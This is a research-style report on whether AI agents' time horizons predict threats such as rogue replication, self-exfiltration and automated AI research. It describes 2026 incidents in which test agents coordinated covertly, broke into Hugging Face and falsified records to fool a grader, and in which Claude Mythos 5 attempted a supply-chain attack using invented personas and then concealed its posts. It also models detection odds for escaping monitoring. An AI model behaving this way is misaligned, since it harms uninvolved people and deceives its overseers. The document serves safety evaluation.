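| Answer customers | 95% | None needed | 95% |
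| Order stock by clicking through the printer's website | 40% | Write a program that sends orders directly | 90% |
| Pack and post the notebooks | 0% | Pay a fulfilment company | 95% |
| Avoid being cheated by suppliers | 50% | Pay through a marketplace that refunds losses | 85% |
| Choose designs that will sell | 50% | Try each design in a small advertisement first | 65% |

With only its own skills, the agent is certain to fail because it has no hands. With workarounds, its chance of success is at most 65 percent, and about 43 percent if the six outcomes are independent. Making the agent a perfect web developer would raise the 43 percent only to 45 percent. Improving its choice of designs from 65 to 80 percent would raise it to 52 percent.

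Each workaround costs money. If a notebook sells for £12 and costs £5 to print and £4 to pack and post, £3 remains for advertising and marketplace fees. An agent that spends more than that will lose money even if it meets every need in the table.

Software skill is useful beyond the website, since the agent also writes code to get around the clumsy ordering process. This supports using software horizons as a warning sign. Few other skills can make up for so many weaker ones, so a long horizon is a reason to worry even about threats that consist mostly of other work.

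The agent is still weakest at choosing designs because judgement is hard to buy. It could hire a consultant, but it would need judgement to tell a good consultant from a bad one and to decide when to ignore the advice. Cheap advertisements help only because customers respond within days, so they would not help with a decision whose results took two years to appear.

Some of AI agents' weaknesses are much more reassuring than others. Poor mouse control offers very little reassurance, because an agent can often use text commands or pay a person to do the clicking. Poor stealth is harder to overcome, because hiring helpers increases the number of people who could expose the agent, and the agent can't learn by trial and error if its first error starts an investigation. METR concluded in 2026 that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation. That conclusion is therefore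 better evidence against rogue replication than a software time horizon is, though METR also expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

A human accomplice who was good at hiding things could weaken that limit too. Recruiting one would take persuasion, which models already do better than experts. But the persuasion experiments fall well short of showing that a model could recruit an accomplice, because giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller favour than helping an escaped AI system evade the police.

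## What does a 50 percent success rate say about long plans and repeated attempts?

A time horizon is based on how often an agent completes one task in one attempt. A rogue agent would have to complete many tasks in a row, which lowers its chances, but it might also get many attempts, which raises them. Either effect can be much larger than the other, so a rogue agent's chance of success could be much higher or much lower than its single-attempt success rate.

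### Chains of steps

Suppose a plan has ten steps and fails if any of them fails. An agent that succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time completes the plan only 11 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it completes the plan 90 percent of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general rule for the number of steps *H* that an agent can complete with probability *s* if each step succeeds with probability *p*:

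$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.9 percent, it has an even chance of completing 693. This gain of less than one percentage point would hardly show on most benchmarks, but it makes the plans that the agent can complete half the time ten times longer.

The rule assumes that every error is fatal, but noticing and repairing mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them. If the agent with 80 percent reliability notices each failed step and can retry it once with the same odds, its success rate per step rises to 96 percent and its chance of completing the ten-step plan rises from 11 to 66 percent. If it notices only half of its failures, its chance of completing the plan is 28 percent.

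Mistakes can also cause more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total of the numbers. This required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation history, models made more errors on later additions, even though a correct addition to a wrong total still counted as correct. This effect was largely absent in models that reason at length before answering, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Keeping a running total is much easier than carrying out a covert operation, but the result makes it hard to argue that long plans must fail simply because small errors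 accumulate.

### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applied the idea of a chain to METR's data. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that it is equally likely to fail in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. Its chance of success then halves with each further horizon length:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

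Here *t* is the human time and *h* is the 50 percent horizon, which works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord's explanation was that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier errors. Judged by eye, this curve fitted the original data about as well as METR's logistic curve, with only one number per agent instead of two.

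The two curves predict very different success rates on long tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 162 minutes, so a 20-hour task is 7.4 half-lives long. Its chance of success on that task is 0.6 percent under Ord's model and 16 percent under the logistic curve.

Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard with a Weibull curve, a standard survival-analysis tool that lets the hazard change during a task. In the notation above, the curve raises *t/h* to a power *k*. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models, and about 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). Because the hazard falls, agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their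 horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

The table applies the three curves to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The Weibull and logistic curves both pass through METR's published 50 and 80 percent horizons.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 52 min | 2 min 21 s | 0.6% |
| Weibull (*k* = 0.67) | 30 min | 18 s | 7% |
| Logistic | 30 min | 36 s | 16% |

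The data do not favour either the Weibull or the logistic curve. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for another seven. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that the two curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit about equally well. They differ mainly for very short and very long tasks, where there is little evidence. Ord noted that in Hamilton's full comparison the Weibull's 99 percent horizon was a twentieth of the logistic's, a much bigger gap than in the table.

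METR's ten failed attempts at projects of more than 20 hours cannot settle the question either. They covered only two projects, and if all five attempts at a project tend to end the same way, the ten attempts amount to only two observations. At a 16 percent success rate, both would be failures about 70 percent of the time.

### One curve, many kinds of task

A falling hazard could mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, perhaps because it has understood the problem. It could also mean that some tasks are easier than others of the same length, which would produce the same curve even if agents never became less likely to fail. Most successes on the longest tasks would then come from the easy ones, so the average success rate would fall more slowly than it does on a typical task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

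Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a logistic curve can always arise this way if the 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, as it is for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That model's hazard could be falling, constant or rising within each task, and we couldn't tell which from any amount of data of the same kind.

Zhao used repeated runs of the same task and found no evidence that the hazard falls within a task. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, Zhao found some evidence that it rises, as it would if errors compounded. That evidence depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and in the newer suite it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

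A 16 percent success rate on 20-hour tasks could mean that the agent has about a one-in-six chance at any such task, or that it reliably completes about one in six of them and has no chance at the rest. The difference matters because a threat is a particular task. In the second case, an evaluator can't tell from the threat's length alone whether the agent could carry it out.

### Measuring high reliability

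An operation in which errors are fatal may require at least 99 percent reliability at each step, which METR's present suite of 228 tasks cannot measure. METR estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. An agent that fails 1 percent of tasks still has a 5 percent chance of passing 300 in a row, so even a perfect record on fewer tasks would be weak evidence of 99 percent reliability. Hamilton estimated that detecting differences at failure rates around 0.01 percent would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

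The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2 percent of them are broken, no model can score above 98 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon comes out as zero. When METR reviewed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's failures, it found problems with 7 of the 170 tasks, or about 4 percent. Running the existing tasks more often would not help much, because it cannot reveal the kinds of task the agent would fail in real use.

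Even METR's 80 percent horizons are disputed. METR derives them from the same two-parameter curve as the 50 percent figure, so an agent that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80 percent horizon. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, allowed tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty and estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete a random task 80 percent of the time only if it took a human less than a minute, compared with METR's figure of 15 minutes. METR staff replied that their curve already reflects much of this variation in difficulty, and one staff member's alternative statistical model gave recent AI models 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's figures.

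Other tests suggest that reliability improves more slowly than average success. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability* describes running each task five times with reworded instructions, on a general assistant benchmark and a customer service simulation. Over 18 months, accuracy improved substantially but reliability only modestly. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports a similar pattern over 24 months, with barely any improvement on open-ended tasks. A longer 50 percent horizon is therefore poor evidence that an agent has become dependable enough for a long operation that cannot tolerate errors.

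### Trying again

An agent that can run several copies of itself, or has time to retry, may need only one success. If attempts were independent, at least one of three tries at a task with a 50 percent success rate would succeed 87.5 percent of the time. But an agent that fails a task once usually fails it again. GPT-5 always solved about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and never solved another third. If it succeeds half the time on the remaining third, three tries raise its overall success rate from 50 percent to only about 62 percent, and more tries cannot raise it above about 67 percent.

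Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. In 83 percent of cases, an agent's repeated runs of a task all had the same result. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates METR's curve predicts, this would have happened in about 60 percent of cases.

This makes retries less useful, but it also makes an agent that succeeds at a task once more likely to succeed at it again. Zhao cites a finding by Merlet Echavarría that requiring four successes out of four shortens the 50 percent horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. The factor would be about 7.6 on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's curve if all tasks of a given length were equally hard for an agent and its runs were independent. An agent that has learned to install a copy of itself on one company's servers could probably do it there repeatedly, at least until the company changed something.

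The third of tasks that GPT-5 "never" solved may include some it could solve occasionally, because METR typically makes only six to eight attempts per task. An agent with a 5 percent chance of success would fail six times in a row 74 percent of the time, and METR would most likely record the task as one the agent could not do. With 100 independent attempts, the same agent would succeed at least once 99 percent of the time. The tests cannot distinguish a task an agent can never complete from one it completes once in 50 tries, and that difference could matter a great deal to an attacker with enough computing power to keep trying.

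Attempts become more independent if the agent varies its approach, or if several models try. METR calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best tested agent on each task. The result was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone. METR warned that this is much too high for any real agent with one attempt per task, because the calculation uses the luckiest agent's results after the fact and may include cheating. But a group that could try many models, and tell when one had succeeded, might get some of that benefit.

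### When failures have a price

Whether an agent gets another attempt depends on who notices its failures. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, fails in a way that ends the whole effort with probability *d*, and otherwise fails without consequences. If the attempts are independent and the agent can keep trying, its chance of eventual success is:

$$P(\text{eventual success}) = \frac{s}{s+d}$$

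Suppose an agent can keep trying until it either succeeds or raises the alarm. If it succeeds in half its attempts and raises the alarm in the other half, it has a 50 percent chance of succeeding first. An agent that succeeds in only 5 percent of attempts but raises the alarm in 1 percent has an 83 percent chance. The second agent is more dangerous here, although the first would have the longer time horizon. METR's suite measures something like the chance of success per attempt (*s*) on harmless tasks, and does not measure the chance of raising the alarm (*d*).

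A 50 percent horizon understates the danger from threats where failures go unnoticed and have little consequence, because the agent can keep trying. An agent looking for a security flaw in software it has downloaded can fail thousands of times on its own computer without anyone knowing. Much resource acquisition is similar, since a rejected job application or an ignored sales message sets the agent back almost nothing. Automated AI research also allows many attempts, because the developer wants the work to succeed and pays for failed experiments. But if the agent mistakes a false result for a discovery, later work will build on the error, so retries help research only to the extent that a person or a test can recognise a success.

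Self-exfiltration from a well-monitored company is the clearest case in which a 50 percent horizon overstates the danger, because the agent may have to get through dozens of steps without triggering an alarm. With a 2 percent risk of detection at each step, an agent that makes no other mistakes would get through 100 steps only 13 percent of the time. The overstatement is much smaller if the company is slow to investigate alarms.

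Rogue replication can move from one category to the other. The first copy to escape may have no second chance, but once there are many copies, losing one matters little. Suppose investigators shut down half of all copies before they replicate, and each of the others sets up three more before it too is shut down. The population then grows by an average of 50 percent per generation, even though half of the copies fail. A population that starts from one copy still dies out 62 percent of the time, but one that starts from ten dies out less than 1 percent of the time if the copies' fates are independent. They would not be independent if all ten used the same payment account, since investigators who found one copy could then find the rest.

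## What do direct tests and real incidents show?

Researchers have tested agents on parts of rogue replication in safe environments and have let agents run small businesses. In July 2026, agents in two separate cybersecurity evaluations also attacked real targets unrelated to their assigned tasks. This evidence is more closely related to the threats than time horizons are, but the tests share several weaknesses of METR's suite, and the attacks happened under conditions that favored the agents.

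### Tests of self-replication

The earliest direct tests were the 12 tasks in METR's 2023 pilot, and agents completed only the easiest. RepliBench, which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI published in April 2025, has 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of a protected system, installing the copy on other computers, and keeping it running there for a long time.

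Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models in the study. Its average chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts was above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine of the 20 on the hardest version of each. Models could rent cloud servers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

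Ten attempts is a generous allowance. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 6.7 percent of the time has an even chance of at least one success in ten, whereas a 50 percent time horizon requires success in half of all single attempts. A result based on ten attempts overstates what the agent could do in a setting where its first failure would raise an alarm.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, so an agent could do many parts of self-replication with a time horizon far below METR's 20-hour bound. Black and colleagues still concluded that the models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves. An agent that can rent a server but can't keep a copy running on it would not last long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that loss of control in general would require a system to combine several abilities in sequence, over a long time and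 in the real world. In February 2026, it judged that current systems could not do this.

Scores on the separate parts have risen quickly. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites AISI's finding that measured self-replication ability rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. We can roughly convert this rise into doublings of the time horizon. The log-odds of success rose by 3.35, from −2.94 to 0.41. On GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's curve, the log-odds change by 0.57 per doubling, so the rise is equivalent to 5.9 doublings. In two years, horizons double 3.4 times at METR's long-run rate and six times at the faster recent rate. Replication scores therefore seem to have kept pace with software horizons. But the comparison uses a slope from a different set of tasks and has only two endpoints, so it can't show much more than that both rose steeply over the same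 period.

Researchers disagree about whether such scores mean that models can replicate. In 2025 Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could start a working copy of themselves without human help. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates that study as weak evidence for autonomous replication and RepliBench as weak evidence against it. Much of the conflict comes from what the two studies counted. Pan and colleagues ran a few complete scenarios and counted a success once the copy was running, while RepliBench has many separate tasks, including those a copy would face afterwards. Neither study showed an agent getting through a realistic series of obstacles, such as finding resources, avoiding detection and adding computing power, without human help.

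Newer tests have filled some of the gaps. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* found that agents could hack into a computer and copy themselves onto it, so nobody has to provide one for the copy. It also predicts that each generation of models will bring self-replication closer to cheap, widely available hardware, where it would be much harder to contain. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* instead tests whether agents copy themselves while doing the ordinary job of keeping a service running as demand changes.

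All these tests are still simpler than the situation a real rogue agent would face. For safety, evaluators use stand-ins for much of the outside world, and they usually test the parts separately. An agent that rents a server in one task starts the next with a fresh server from the evaluator, so it never faces the investigation that the way it rented the first one might have attracted a week later. A high score on a replication test is therefore better evidence of the necessary technical skills than a long time horizon is, but it is hardly better evidence that the agent could keep the resources it gained.

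### Running a business

Tests of whether agents can earn money have lasted longer than most replication tests. In Vending-Bench, a simulation Andon Labs published in February 2025, an agent runs a vending machine for months of simulated time. It starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a small daily fee. No single step is difficult. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, while the one human tester ended with $844. But every model had runs that collapsed. An agent might misread a delivery date, find it had nothing to sell, and pursue irrelevant ideas instead of recovering.

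Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same thing with real money in Project Vend. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and it lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost, let employees talk it into discounts and told customers to pay into an account it had made up. By December 2025, newer models with better tools and stricter procedures had almost eliminated loss-making weeks, but customers could still manipulate the agent. In a separate trial at the Wall Street Journal, reporters persuaded it to give away most of its stock, and it lost more than $1,000.

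Project Vend is one of very few experiments in which people actively tried to take an agent's resources away, and they often succeeded. It provides direct evidence about whether an agent can protect its resources, an ability that is central to rogue replication and that METR's suite hardly tests. But the setting was friendly, since the agent's job was to please its customers. A rogue agent could refuse to bargain with anyone.

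In 2025, METR cited the errors in these shops as part of its evidence that benchmarks overstate real ability, and the errors became less serious within a year. On Vending-Bench 2, a harder version that covers a full year, Claude Opus 4.5 finished with about $5,000 and Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, with about $8,000. After subtracting the starting $500, profit rose by a factor of 1.7 between the two models, while METR's time horizon rose by a factor of 2.5. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, so the better model still missed most of the available profit. To support itself, however, an agent needs only enough profit to cover its own costs, though in the real shops people also supplied the bank account and legal identity and stocked the shelves.

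### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers, took full control of one and obtained limited private data. Agents later gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

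The agents were trying to pass their test, and many had tasks that may have had no solution. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Within hours, agents had worked out the hidden texts by another route. But they believed that a grader would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained improperly, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

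This fits METR's view that agents are weak at strategic judgement. In its 2025 argument, METR treated such weaknesses as a source of safety, but at Hugging Face, bad decisions led to the attack. Agents that understood their situation better would have submitted their answers or given up, with no reason to break into another company. An evaluator who looked only at solved tasks would have recorded most of these runs as failures, which lower a model's score.

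Coordination was the most surprising ability to appear. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the others useful information. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

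A simple model shows why sharing discoveries helps so much. Suppose an attack has *k* steps, each of *n* agents has a chance *p* of finding out how to do any given step, and one agent's discovery is enough for all of them:

$$P(\text{group succeeds}) = \left(1-(1-p)^n\right)^k$$

If the attack has five steps and an agent has a 10 percent chance of completing each one, a single agent completes the attack once in 100,000 tries. If 50 agents work separately, the chance that any of them completes it is about 1 in 2,000. If they share each discovery, the chance is 97 percent. These figures assume that the agents' attempts are independent, but attempts by copies of the same model will not be. If 50 copies are only as varied as ten independent agents, the chance with sharing is 12 percent, which is still more than 200 times the chance for 50 agents working separately. METR's time horizon can't measure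 this advantage from sharing because it covers one agent making one attempt.

The agents also went unnoticed for a long time, more because monitoring was weak than because they hid well. An OpenAI team saw some of the messages in late May. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage, and the repairs deleted their message board. The responders did not know what the board was for, and agents had rebuilt it by 8 July. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to discover the attack. OpenAI had not been running its monitors of models' reasoning on these evaluations, and it later found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

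Where agents did conceal things, METR found that the target was the automated grader rather than people. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained falsified records. All of these were small and obvious tests, though METR might have missed more skillful ones. After Hugging Face locked the agents out, one concluded that the server was probably overloaded and that it should wait. The situation had the messiness feature that Kwa and colleagues call "difficult counterfactuals."

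The agents never became independent. OpenAI reports no copying of weights, and the agents did not earn money or pay for computers. They took over some computing power that another company's customer had rented and used it as a base, but the models still ran on OpenAI's machines. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. The attack soon lost momentum, whereas a rogue population would have to survive this kind of event.

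Besides the unsolvable tasks and missing monitors, the agents had large computing budgets, some lasting days, and fewer safeguards than OpenAI's released products. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with the scaffold and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Some of the original agents also refused to take part.

How well the agents worked together is somewhat uncertain. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5 percent of the agents involved. They warned that it might have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. Both companies confirmed the intrusion itself, so the evidence that it happened does not depend on this analysis.

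Time horizons would not have predicted the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol's was about 11 hours, below the 20-hour bound that METR had judged safe in 2025. METR had drawn conclusions only about automated research and rogue replication, neither of which happened, so the break-in does not refute them. But anyone who took the bound to mean that agents could not cause serious trouble would have been wrong. Tests closer to the threat gave better warnings. By the end of May, the newest models had become too capable for AISI's hacking tasks to measure, and METR had warned that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorized deployments. Even so, the scale of the incident surprised specialists. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "absolutely wild" and said it might be the last such warning.

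### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

On 28 July 2026, AISI discovered an incident in its own testing. It had given seven models a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network, with internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

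In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. The agent researched the project's maintainers and used several invented people to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

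Unlike the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, the maintainer had good reason to be careful, and inventing several supporters did not help. One refusal cannot show that models are bad at such persuasion, but it is a reason not to assume that an advantage with paid volunteers carries over to people who are guarding something. Mythos 5 was also poor at hiding. It used an anonymity network to get around restrictions, and the unusual traffic set off the alarm. AISI ended all the runs within an hour.

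Several conditions made the behavior more likely. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The mistake was only part of the cause, because Mythos 5 did similar things in other runs with the instructions it needed.

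It is not clear whether Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues put models in 100 simulated scenarios where they could attack people unconnected with their task. Mythos 5 often decided that these people were part of the simulation, and gave bad reasons. It also frequently attacked in scenarios where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other companies' models, and advised evaluators not to dismiss bad behavior just because a model says it thinks it is being tested.

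A time horizon measures a model's ability at assigned tasks, not what it will do to complete them. From a long software horizon, a reader might have predicted that Mythos 5 could keep working on an obstacle for days, but not that it would invent people to get past one, since METR's suite has no people to deceive. Models in the same evaluation also differed greatly in their willingness to take unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21 percent) and 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3 percent).

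### What an incident can prove

The table sets the two July incidents against the main demands of rogue replication.

| Demand | OpenAI's agents | Mythos 5 in AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into protected systems | Succeeded at several organizations | Tried through malicious code, and failed |
| Deceiving people | Rarely tried | Tried repeatedly, without success in the main attack |
| Coordinating with other agents | Hundreds worked together for days | One left notes and accounts that later agents used |
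| Avoiding detection | Lasted for weeks with little monitoring | Own attempt at concealment raised the alarm |
| Copying its own weights | None reported | None reported |
| Paying its own way | Not tried | Not tried |

One success is enough to show that something is possible, so nobody can now argue that AI agents are unable to break into a real company or organize themselves in large numbers, at least under the conditions of July 2026. But we can't calculate a success rate from incidents, because people notice and investigate the attempts that went furthest.

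A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model would rarely succeed. Even if all nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions had been serious attempts at the same attack, nine failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 28 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. AISI wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

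To estimate how common such events are, investigators also need to know how many runs could have produced one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Only 9.2 million of those transcripts, about 2 percent, contained enough signs of internet access for a closer look, and in many of those the agent may have had no real opportunity to attack anything. Dividing four by 481 million would therefore give a misleadingly low rate.

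One of the four cases bears directly on METR's 20-hour bound. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real system, not a simulated one. The released version had a time horizon of 12 hours, well below the bound. Surviving as a rogue agent would take much more than breaking into one system, but that is among the harder technical steps.

Nobody has reported an AI system living independently of humans on resources it acquired itself. How much this says about ability depends on how often systems try. Suppose a capable system attempts to escape in a fraction *a* of its runs, succeeds in a fraction *s* of its attempts, and people notice a fraction *v* of its successes. The chance that nobody sees an escape in *n* independent runs is:

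$$P(\text{no escape seen}) = (1 - a\,s\,v)^n$$

If a system tries to escape once in 10,000 runs, succeeds half the time and is always noticed, the chance of seeing no escape in 1,000 runs is 95 percent. For a system that cannot escape, the chance is 100 percent, so seeing no escapes would hardly help anyone tell the two systems apart. Over a million runs with a real opportunity to escape, the capable system would almost certainly do so at least once, so seeing no escapes would be strong evidence that the system being tested cannot escape.

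Available evidence suggests that *a* has been very small. AISI reported no spontaneous self-replication attempts in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose to 60 percent. The July agents wanted to finish their tasks, and copying themselves to other computers would not obviously have helped. The lack of rogue copies so far is therefore mostly evidence about what models have tried to do, which can change between models. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication between agents became more common during a single training run.

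## Can a time horizon rule out automated AI research?

If a time horizon can rule out any of the four threats, it should be automated AI research. The agents don't have to escape or hide. The developer wants them to succeed, pays for their computers and gives them work that often resembles METR's test tasks.

METR ruled out automated AI research in November 2025 mostly because agents needed supervision. Checking their code would take too long to allow a tenfold speed-up, and they were too unreliable to work unchecked. The time horizon supports only the claim about reliability. METR had to use other evidence to judge how long supervision takes and how serious a failure would be.

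### From success rates to time saved

Suppose a task takes a researcher time *T* by hand. With an agent, the researcher spends *p* writing the prompt, *w* waiting and *c* checking the result, and does the task by hand if the result is no good. If the agent succeeds with probability *s*, then on average:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{T}{p + w + c + (1-s)\,T}$$

For a one-hour task and an agent with a one-hour horizon, *s* is one half. If prompting, waiting and checking take 10 minutes in total, the average time is 40 minutes and the researcher works 1.5 times as fast. If they take 40 minutes, the average is 70 minutes and the agent slows the researcher down, even though its horizon is the same.

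METR's argument follows from this formula. A tenfold speed-up leaves six minutes per hour of work for everything in the denominator. If an agent fails a fifth of its tasks, the researcher spends 12 minutes per hour of work on repairs alone, which limits the speed-up to fivefold even if supervision takes no time.

That limit disappears if the researcher sends failed work back to the agent instead of redoing it by hand. Suppose each attempt takes five minutes of the researcher's time and attempts are independent. At 80 percent success, a task takes 1.25 attempts on average, or 6 minutes 15 seconds of the researcher's time, and the speed-up is 9.6-fold. An agent that fails a task once usually fails it again, so the real speed-up would be lower. But quick checking can make up for a lot of unreliability. Time horizons don't measure how long a person would need to check the result, because a program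 scores METR's test tasks.

### Two trials with programmers

A randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025 gave some direct evidence on working time. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by about 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent, as METR (2026) restates the result.

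The best agents of that period had time horizons of about an hour. For a one-hour task, the formula gives a 19 percent slowdown if the agent succeeds half the time and takes 41 minutes to supervise, but also if it never succeeds and wastes 11 minutes. When METR ran an agent on a few of the trial's tasks, its code often passed the tests but very rarely passed manual review, which suggests that the second case is closer to the truth. The trial did not measure these times separately, so its result is weak evidence about what a better agent would do.

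METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks in the no-AI group, and another avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more people to decline.

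A trial can miss a large speed-up if developers don't submit the tasks that AI helps with most. Suppose these tasks make up 30 percent of a developer's work, measured by the hours they would take without AI, and AI cuts their time to a tenth. If the other 70 percent takes 18 percent less time, the work as a whole takes 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.60 of the original time. The true speed-up is then about 1.7 times, but a trial that includes only the other tasks would find 1.2. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to adjust for differences between tasks and developers, using assumptions that deliberately favoured large effects, and estimated a speed-up of 20 percent, but no adjustment can show how AI would have changed tasks that nobody submitted.

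Some developers also found it hard to record their time, because they often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. This brings *w* in the formula close to zero. It also makes timing a single task nearly meaningless when one person supervises several agents. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) therefore lists automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts as another way to estimate the time saved.

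In its 2025 argument, METR cited the first trial as evidence that real gains lag behind test scores. The second trial was already under way, and METR later concluded from it that newer models probably sped developers up. The lag was real in early 2025, but an evaluator could not safely assume it would last a year.

### What workers report

Surveys are easier to run than trials, but their results depend heavily on how the question is worded. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. An interactive dashboard, for example, might take days to build by hand but add little to the project, so building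 it quickly with AI does little to speed up the research.

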